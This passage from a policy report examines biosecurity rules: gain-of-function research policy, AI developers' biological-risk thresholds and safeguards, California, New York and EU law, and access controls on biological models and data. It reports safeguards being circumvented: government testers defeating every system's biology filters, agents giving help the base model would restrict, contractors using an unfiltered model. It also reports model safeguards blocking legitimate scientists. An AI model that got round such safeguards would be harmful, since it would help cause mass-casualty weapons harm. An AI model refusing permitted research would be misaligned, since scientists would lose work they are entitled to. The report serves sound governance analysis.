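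Gigi Gronvall, a Johns Hopkins biosecurity specialist, thinks the government intends to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research. Wain-Hobson replies that NIH has no reason to discourage work it pays for. But unclear rules with heavy penalties can discourage research whatever officials intend. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says the policy isn't meant to impede basic research or publication, but that may not persuade a university lawyer worried about a five-year ban.

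Part of the disagreement is about whether the riskiest experiments produce anything useful. W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* in August that gain-of-function research is essential for detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson answers that the two confuse ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and asks for one example in which the dangerous kind helped to develop a test, drug or vaccine. Such an example would weaken the case for a complete ban, but only if safer methods, such as work with isolated proteins, could not have achieved the same result.

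Other critics think the policy is too weak. Fleetwood objects in *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition* that taxpayers will still fund potential gain-of-function research and the computer design of new agents. The policy does permit both, but as he notes, it requires a review of potential gain-of-function projects to ensure that they don't meet the definition of dangerous research.

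Privately funded research is a bigger gap. According to a footnote in the policy, Congress would have to act to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States. The review body may also not be independent, since the agencies that fund the research set it up and government officials can sit on it. The *Risky Research Review Act*, a 2024 Senate bill, would instead have created a separate agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, to review proposals for federal funding.

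### Guidance since July

Much of this depends on details that agencies have not yet supplied. The policy gave them until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance and publish lists of foreign entities of concern. Another passage allows 180 days for agency guidance, until 16 January 2027. By mid-November the guidance, the lists and the names of the review body's members did not seem to be public.

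NIH promised in its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) to issue its guidance within 120 days. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, work that the agency has identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research remains paused until it sets its own requirements. A delay therefore prolongs the pause for these projects, including any that the review body would have approved.

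On 19 August NIH published a separate draft policy on laboratory safety and took comments until 19 October (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The current guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would extend them to other biohazards, including unmodified agents that cause human disease (comparison by NIH (2026)). But the policy would apply to research "in laboratory settings", so it probably wouldn't require anyone to review a design that exists only on a computer.

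## Duties on developers of general-purpose AI models

The federal research policy mostly does not cover biological design done on a computer, but a company that runs a chatbot can refuse to help with it. Until recently, companies decided for themselves when a model had become dangerous enough to need special safeguards. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have now turned parts of this practice into law. The state laws mainly require companies to publish their rules and report serious incidents, while the EU can also restrict or withdraw a model.

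### How companies set their thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels for biology. A model is "High" if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human help. A High model needs safeguards against misuse and theft before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

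That same month, OpenAI said its models were approaching the High level. *How to solve AI biosecurity* contrasts this with a review four months earlier, in which researchers from several institutions concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. OpenAI first applied the High level in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use software. The company said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe harm.

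OpenAI's main safeguard works in two steps. First, a classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories, checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a second model analyzes the conversation in more detail and can block the answer. OpenAI can also ban the user.

Anthropic had taken a similar step in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The company says it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to make such weapons. It therefore applied protections called AI Safety Level 3, which include deployment measures, such as access controls and rapid response to new problems, and security measures to protect the model itself.

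Both companies acted because they couldn't rule out the danger. That standard requires less evidence than showing that a model helps, so their decisions are compatible with the laboratory trial that found no clear benefit for beginners.

In 2026 Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model, began to use two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

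Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could save even experts substantial time. It has treated later models the same way. Anthropic gives Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities" (Anthropic). The company has not found that any model has reached CB-2. In its August 2026 risk report, it rates the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty, according to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

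Developers sometimes add safeguards before a model reaches the relevant threshold. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, yet it added protections against both kinds of weapon. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that companies are therefore making many decisions that no published rule covers. It proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon. The levels would help outsiders predict what a company will do, though each would need its own tests.

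### How good the tests are

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight developers and found that they relied heavily on public question sets. Models soon reached the top scores on these, and it was unclear what those scores meant for the real risk. Judgments about CB-2 therefore depend more on experts who work with a model and assess how useful it is.

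*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But it estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main tests, and says only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Suppose, hypothetically, that each expert had a one in ten chance of finding a way to get dangerous help from a model. If they worked independently, the chance that they would all miss it would be about 73% with three experts (0.9³ ≈ 0.73) and about 4% with thirty (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

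The critique also questions an automated test in which models had to analyse and design RNA sequences. The model had two hours with computing tools and an allowance of one million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), which would cost about $50. People doing the same task had two to three hours, and scientists with the right skills earn roughly $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. AI models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so the test may have understated what a determined team could get from the model.

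Software around a model can have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an AI agent gave assistance that the underlying model would have restricted. A company that tests only the model could therefore miss abilities and weaknesses that appear in the product.

### SecureBio's review of the February report

The most obvious objection to this system is that a developer sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its own product has passed. In February 2026 Anthropic published the first of its regular risk reports. SecureBio, the organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, reviewed the chemical and biological section, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio called its review "the first of its kind", according to Homeland Security Newswire.

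SecureBio's reviewers worked from the unredacted report. Such access matters in biology because some of the best evidence that a model is dangerous is too dangerous to publish. The critique of Mythos 5.1 cites SecureBio's account as a template for how outsiders could check a company's claims, which requires giving an assessor all the non-public data behind the decision and answers to follow-up questions. The assessor can then tell the public whether the evidence supports the conclusion without releasing the evidence.

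Outside review can change a report. METR (2026) reviewed another section, which contained Anthropic's argument about AI that automates AI research, and did not think the original version adequately supported its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

But a reviewer who starts from a company's report can easily miss a risk the company left out. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and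 produced around 133 million exchanges.

The February report had not treated these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the biological risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

When Anthropic found the gap, it used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search what people had typed. Of the 1,197 transcripts the search marked as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but it depends on the search having caught the conversations that mattered. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist.

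A few contractors on the same platforms also exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes, The Next Web reports.

A review also goes out of date quickly. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equal to several release cycles of progress, so SecureBio's findings can't be carried over to the newer models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can demand an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report was published. Anthropic also disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1, even though it gave outsiders a near-final version to test for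 other dangers.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, which took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of the listed ways, which include expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The definition incorporates the idea of uplift by excluding information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere.

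New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, starting in 2028.

The EU AI Act covers more models than California's law because its computing threshold is a tenth as high. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The act's definition of systemic risk doesn't specify a number of deaths, but it includes serious effects on public health and safety that could spread widely, and Peppin et al. (2025) point out that the act mentions biological risk in this context. Developers of models with systemic risk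 must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) details how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the act. Biological attacks are among the four risks that every signatory must assess, including the risk that a model makes it much easier for someone to develop or release a weapon. The code also asks for independent outside evaluators in most cases, which SB 53 does not.

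| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Much the same as California | Large-scale harm to public health or safety, among other things |
| Main companies covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California | Over 10²⁵ operations, whatever the revenue |
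| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the code, 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

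### One finding under each set of rules

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it in the United States and the EU on 1 March 2027. On 10 February, its testers conclude that the model could significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological agent.

Under the company's framework, this finding means the model needs stronger safeguards. If the framework resembles OpenAI's, the safeguards must be in place before release. If they aren't ready by 1 March, the company should delay, but its executives make that decision and could also change the framework. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant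 lead over its competitors.

In California the finding is not an incident, so the 15-day deadline doesn't apply. By 1 March the company must publish a report on the model that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. If employees are already using the model, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. No official can stop the release, but if the company releases the model without safeguards the framework requires, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

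The position in New York is similar. In Illinois the audits would still be almost a year away.

The company would already have notified the European Commission about the model, probably during training, because developers must do so within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the computing threshold. If the company has signed the code, it must also decide before release whether the biological risk is acceptable, and give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining its decision, normally by the release date.

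The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report first, but it can ask for more information, test the model and, if it finds a serious risk, have the model restricted or withdrawn. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to impose fines. The maximum for this company would be $600 million (3% of $20 billion), or 600 times the Californian penalty for a single violation.

Suppose the company releases the model with safeguards, and in June someone gets round them and makes an agent that kills one person. The code would give the company 10 days to report the death after learning that its model was involved. The deadlines in California and New York might never start, because their definition of a catastrophe begins at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If 60 people died, the company would have 72 hours to inform New York and 15 days to inform California, or 24 hours if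 others were in imminent danger.

A safeguard failure that harms nobody can also fall outside these rules. Anthropic had no classifiers on contractor traffic for 11 months, and this probably wouldn't have been a reportable incident under SB 53 because no known harm resulted. The public learned of it because Anthropic chose to disclose it. Aviation regulators learn a lot from reports of near misses, and a similar reporting duty for AI developers would have brought this failure to a regulator's attention in April.

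Anthropic acted voluntarily when it blocked scientists whose work looked dangerous, and Gounder argues that legal guardrails are missing. SB 53, in force since January, provides some, but it doesn't require developers to refuse dangerous requests or report the users who make them. DNA screeners covered by NSTM-6 will have to send flagged orders straight to federal authorities, but a chatbot company has no equivalent duty if it sees the same person planning the experiment.

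### Government testers and the White House accord

Governments can also test models themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have agreements with leading developers that let them examine some models before release. Both bodies have staff with security clearances and access to threat information that companies lack, which is particularly useful in biology.

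OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that the UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says its experts got past the safeguards of every system they tested. However, the time they needed to get past the biological safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. So the safeguards can stop a casual user and slow down a skilled one, but a company shouldn't count on them to stop a persistent expert.

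These tests depend on the companies' cooperation. Neither institute can compel access to a model or stop its release, and a developer that expects a bad result could decline to take part.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 doesn't change this. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its value for biosecurity will depend on whether the audit teams include biologists and may examine contractor platforms and similar places, as well as the company's written account of its risks.

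### Federal attempts to override state laws

The state laws may not last. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The order can't repeal SB 53, since only Congress or a court can set aside a state law.

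If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, large developers would lose their only clear legal duty in the United States to publish how they assess biological risk. They would still have duties in the EU, and many would probably keep publishing reports, but a company under commercial pressure could stop.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would require developers to test for four kinds of risk, publish the results and issue a risk report at least every six months. It argued that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passes a strong law. A single national rule would have advantages for biosecurity, because a federal agency could compare a company's findings with classified information about threats, which a state emergency office is less able to do.

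### Thresholds that change

Companies can rewrite their thresholds, as Anthropic did with CB-2 in 2026. The earlier wording covered a model that could "significantly help" certain groups to develop new weapons. The later wording requires that the model be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

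The change in wording could affect whether a model meets the threshold. As The Next Web points out, Anthropic's August report says its models may give significant uplift to the relevant groups but don't meet the new threshold. On a plain reading of the old wording, they might have met it. thezvi also worries that the new version considers only whether a model can replace experts, when it might help a team build a weapon in other ways.

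There are good reasons to revise a threshold. The phrase "significantly help" is so vague that almost any capable research tool could meet it, and a company that could never relax a rule would be reluctant to write a strict one. thezvi accepts this, but argues that changing a threshold should require much stronger justification when a model is about to cross it. He now expects developers to act sensibly when a model is obviously dangerous, regardless of the threshold, and to find a way around the threshold when they think the danger is slight. That may produce reasonable decisions, but it makes it hard for outsiders to hold a company accountable.

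SB 53 addresses part of the problem by requiring a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Officials don't have to agree with the reasons. The duty also may not cover every document. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the company's scaling policy, which contains the CB levels, as voluntary and lists a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that covers biological threats. A company with both could loosen the voluntary policy and still comply with the legally required framework. The simplest remedy would be for legislators or a standards body to define the threshold, though they would have to update it about as often as the companies do.

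### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these safeguards stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. The EU could order the company to stop offering the model, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. The decision to release the weights is therefore the last point at which a rule can have much effect.

SB 53 and the EU AI Act both apply to open-weight models above their computing thresholds. They don't cover models below those thresholds, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing power. By contrast, Forkast, a trade publication, reports that a White House framework of August 2026 excludes open-weight models from federal security review. If so, the review would not cover the models for which mistakes are hardest to correct.

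Supporters of open models reply that such models let independent scientists check results, keep sensitive data on their own computers and avoid depending on a few companies. They also say developers can test for the danger before release. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and concluded that even this version did not reach its "High" capability threshold. This is the right kind of test for an open model, because it measures how capable an attacker could make the model. The test doesn't cover better retraining methods invented later, so a developer needs to leave a wide margin below the threshold.

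### Scientists who get blocked

NTI interviewed people who use AI for biology and found that model safeguards often restrict well-intentioned uses, which can hinder useful research. Some experts had noticed developers slowing their efforts to connect chatbots to biological software, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI were being cautious.

Cases Anthropic disclosed in September show how hard it is to tell legitimate work from misuse. Over 30 days, the company identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. In one of the five cases it described, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for research on how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic said it couldn't be certain whether any of the scientists intended harm. Some users had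 hidden the purpose of their research or bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions, which is stronger evidence of misuse than the subject of their questions.

Newer models, including Claude Fable 5, restrict a much wider range of questions. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that none of the biological cases involved Fable or the Mythos models. The stronger safeguards may have kept such users away, but fewer people may also have been using these models because they were newer.

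The Next Web notes that Anthropic has since loosened the biological safeguards on one public model. The company now aims to answer harmless questions freely, refuse the most dangerous ones and let verified users ask about the rest. OpenAI has a similar trusted-access programme. This is managed access applied to a chatbot, and it can share the bias towards established institutions that Carter and Butchello warned about. The laws penalise companies that fail to manage catastrophic risk, but SB 53 gives scientists no right to an explanation or an appeal when a model refuses a legitimate question.

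## Controls on biological AI models and their training data

The laws on general-purpose models apply mainly to a few large companies. Biological AI models are usually much smaller than general-purpose ones, many come from universities and non-profit institutes, and their developers often publish them in full. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools that the survey assessed in detail, 82.5% had at least one open component. Among the tools it rated potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open, and it found no sign that developers controlled the riskier tools more tightly.

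No US law appears to require the developer of a typical biological model to test it before release or to limit who can download it. University laboratories have far less than the $500 million in revenue that triggers the heaviest duties in California's SB 53, and their models are far below that law's computing threshold. The federal policy on high-risk research mostly leaves out in silico work. Most of the options for controls are voluntary or still proposals.

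| Measure | What it does | Position in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for biological models | Makes developers report large training runs | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Data exclusion | Leaves sensitive data out of training | Voluntary |
| Evaluation before release | Tests a model for dangerous abilities | Voluntary for nearly all biological models |
| Managed access | Gives riskier models only to users who pass checks | Proposed framework; some developers already do it |
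| Biosecurity Data Levels | Restrict new data according to risk | Proposal |
| Biodesign Metadata Exchange | Sends a design's history to the DNA supplier | Proposed standard, with trial software |
| Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act | Protects genetic databases from attack | Bill in Congress |

### The limits of a computing threshold

The United States briefly had a rule for biological models. President Biden's AI order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require companies to report the training plans, security and safety test results for their most powerful models. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the rule covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training used mainly biological sequences. The order didn't give officials the power to stop a release, and President Trump revoked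 it in January 2025.

Evo 2, released a month later, is an example of a model that a threshold like this would cover. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed it with several partners. Evo 2 learns from DNA sequences, and can predict the effects of mutations and write new DNA. According to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, it has 40 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides.

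By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of data, which for Evo 2 is a single DNA letter. Roughly two of the six are used to make a prediction and four to correct the model.

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The sources differ slightly on the amount of data. The chipmaker NVIDIA puts the dataset at 8.85 trillion nucleotides, and the *Nature* paper on the model, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), rounds this to 9 trillion. The model was probably trained on some sequences more than once, which would explain the higher number. Using 8.85 trillion gives 2.1 × 10²⁴, so the estimate is still about 2 × 10²⁴. The rule of thumb comes from a different type of model, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 20 to change the conclusion.

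Training Evo 2 therefore took about 20 times as much computing as the order's biological threshold, but only about 1/45 as much as the general threshold, which California's law also uses. A regulator who wants to know about the largest biological models needs a separate, lower threshold for them.

It is less clear whether the order would have covered Evo 2. The reporting duty applied to "companies", a word the order didn't define, and the Arc Institute is a non-profit. The order was also about "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that people can use in a wide range of contexts. According to Asimov Press, a smaller version of Evo 2 has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion nucleotides. By the same formula, its training took 1.008 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% over the computing threshold, but the model seems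 too small to meet the definition.

The 1% difference would not make the model safer. What a biological model can do depends heavily on its training data, which the amount of computing does not measure. Evo 2 is huge, but its developers left many viruses out of its training data. In a hypothetical example, another laboratory trains a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion units of data about how one dangerous virus spreads. The training would take 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than one ten-thousandth of the threshold, but this small model could be much more worrying than Evo 2.

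Developers also learn to get the same performance from smaller models. According to the software page for *Evo 2*, a later version with 20 billion parameters performs as well as the one with 40 billion. Over time, a fixed threshold would exclude models as capable as those it once covered.

Still, a threshold is easy to apply, and a developer knows before training starts whether a model will exceed it. It can be used to flag models for a closer look, but it's a poor basis for deciding which ones are dangerous. A rule that also took into account the type of training data would do better.

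### Leaving data out and testing the result

Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the model then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. When users asked it to write sequences for such viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. Excluding this data is a safeguard that, unlike a chatbot filter, doesn't depend on judging what a user intends.

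However, Chan and colleagues later found that others can partly undo the exclusion once a model is public. The exclusion also makes the model less useful to vaccine developers, who need to understand the same viruses.

Developers currently have to guess which data to leave out of training. Jassi Pannu, a health-security researcher at Johns Hopkins, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses a meaningful risk. Some teams may therefore exclude far more than they need to, and others may exclude nothing.

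The alternative is to evaluate the finished model. In March 2024, more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins signed voluntary commitments, including to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and to help identify and reduce the risks of their own tools. The DNA commitment is easy to follow and check, but the risk commitment is harder because, as Carter and Butchello point out, developers have had few resources to help them decide which tools are risky or what to do about them.

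The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published a detailed scoring guide in 2025, which Carter and Butchello use as a starting point. They suggest that a tool deserves a higher risk level if it was trained on new laboratory data that nobody else has, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism. A full assessment would also need people who understand how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck, and few university laboratories know anyone with that expertise.

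Computer tests can show how well a biological model predicts results that scientists already have. But testing whether a new and harmful design works would require building it, which could itself be research that the federal government now refuses to fund. Evaluators therefore have to use harmless stand-ins, such as viruses that infect only bacteria, and judge how far the results apply to harmful designs.

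### Biosecurity Data Levels

The Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) proposal would control access to the most sensitive new data on viruses before it becomes generally available to AI developers. Bloomfield and colleagues described it in *Science* in February 2026 and gave more detail in a companion paper.

The proposal sorts data by what an AI model could reasonably be expected to learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Access |
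|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | No restriction |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
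| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their own code there and take out only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY works this way with health records in England. An environment for AI would also need enough computing power to train large models, and could stop users from taking out the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

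A collection of genomes from soil bacteria belongs in BDL-0, so a laboratory can post it online. A survey of viruses in tomato plants belongs in BDL-1 because plants are eukaryotes, even though these viruses don't infect people. Users would have to register to access the survey.

The third dataset measures how well antibodies from vaccinated people recognise different variants of a respiratory virus. It links changes in the virus to their effects, the type of information that most concerns Bloomfield and colleagues. It belongs in at least BDL-3. It may belong in BDL-4 if the virus comes from a family that could cause a human pandemic, but the current descriptions of the two levels overlap enough that reasonable people could disagree. Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary and want the final rules to specify virus families, types of data and quantities.

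The four restricted levels mention only viruses. If they are read literally, data on dangerous bacteria and toxins would stay in BDL-0, although Carter and Butchello list toxin design among the ways people could misuse AI tools. A narrow scheme is easier to run and defend, and viruses are probably the most likely cause of a pandemic, but the scheme doesn't provide complete protection.

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics, to write the rules. The lead scientist on a project would classify its data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline. The board itself would review the most worrying types of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

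The deadlines and appeals respond to problems with the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data. These committees can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to challenge. Bloomfield and colleagues also want the rules to bind privately funded scientists, whom the federal rules on risky research don't cover. If Congress is slow to act, they suggest that NIH start with the scientists it funds.

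The proposal applies only to new data, since nobody can withdraw data that is already public. It gives more protection if future data matters more than past data. NTI has argued that much biological data is still to come, and the measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour are expensive to produce. But some models already predict how well viruses will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, restricting the laboratory measurements will achieve less, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise the levels.

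Axios reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the proposed framework. But according to Bloomfield and colleagues, those researchers endorsed the broader idea of data controls, at a meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering.

### Who may use a model

Managed access applies the same kind of sorting to finished models. Carter and Butchello would make it easier to use a hosted version of a model, which stays on the developer's or a platform's computers, than to download it. At the lowest risk level, however, anyone could do either.

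| Risk level | Example | Who may download it | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | Covers proteins or genomes from many organisms, without laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 | Designs gene-therapy viruses that avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
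| 4 | Learned from dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new laboratory data on variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

At level 2, an institutional email address might be enough. At level 3, the host could hold a video call or ask for government identification, and look for publications or other links to the scientific community. At level 4, the host would also check the project, for example by asking for grant documents or contacting a colleague.

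*Know Your Scientist* proposes a similar system with three tiers, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. It argues for checking people because no one can yet reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do, so a filter on a model's outputs will miss some dangerous sequences.

Some companies already restrict access to the weights of their biological models, partly for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 as a hosted service and has released a smaller version for academic research.

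Evo 2 seems to belong at level 2 or above, so under this framework its developers would have given the weights only to identified users. Instead, they published the weights, code and training data. Stanford Engineering's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology* reports that researchers around the world have since downloaded the model and that their feedback has helped to develop it. Most of them could probably have passed a simple identity check. Managed access would mainly have burdened the team running the checks and the few users who couldn't easily prove who they were.

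That drawback matters in a university. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, says that these committees have only recently learned to value open software, and that most wouldn't give the same credit for a model with restricted access. Someone also has to maintain a hosted service after the students who built it have left. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. This might do more than an appeal to responsibility, since developers would gain something by agreeing.

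### Recording where a design came from

The Biodesign Metadata Exchange would help at a later stage, when someone orders DNA. Screening software may return no useful information about a sequence unlike any in nature. The supplier then has to either spend time contacting the customer or fill the order without knowing what it's for, as NTI's *Risky Business* explains.

*A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025), by NTI and the biological design software company Lattice Automation, describes a standard record that would accompany a DNA sequence. Suppose a scientist designs an enzyme with an AI tool, and a second program adapts its DNA for use in yeast. The record would contain the sequence before and after the change, the programs and their settings, the date, the user, the intended purpose and the results of any earlier security checks. The supplier could then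 see that an odd-looking sequence began as an ordinary enzyme.

The proposal assumes that nobody has tampered with the software that creates or reads the record. A malicious customer could use software that keeps no record, or give a false purpose. The exchange would therefore probably be better at clearing honest orders than at catching dishonest ones. Clearing honest orders is still useful because it leaves suppliers more time for the orders they can't explain. A missing record would be suspicious only if most honest customers sent one, and companies may hesitate to do so because it would show a supplier how they arrived at a valuable design.

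### Protecting data from theft

In September 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10568 and S. 5522). According to the National Law Review, the bill would have the Department of Homeland Security treat systems that hold genomic sequences and other sensitive biometric data as critical infrastructure, the category that includes power grids. The department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, would oversee their security, train federal staff and take steps to protect the data. The bill has little to do with what AI models learn. It follows a recommendation in NSCEB's *Protect Critical Biotechnology Infrastructure*. Like the DNA screening bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

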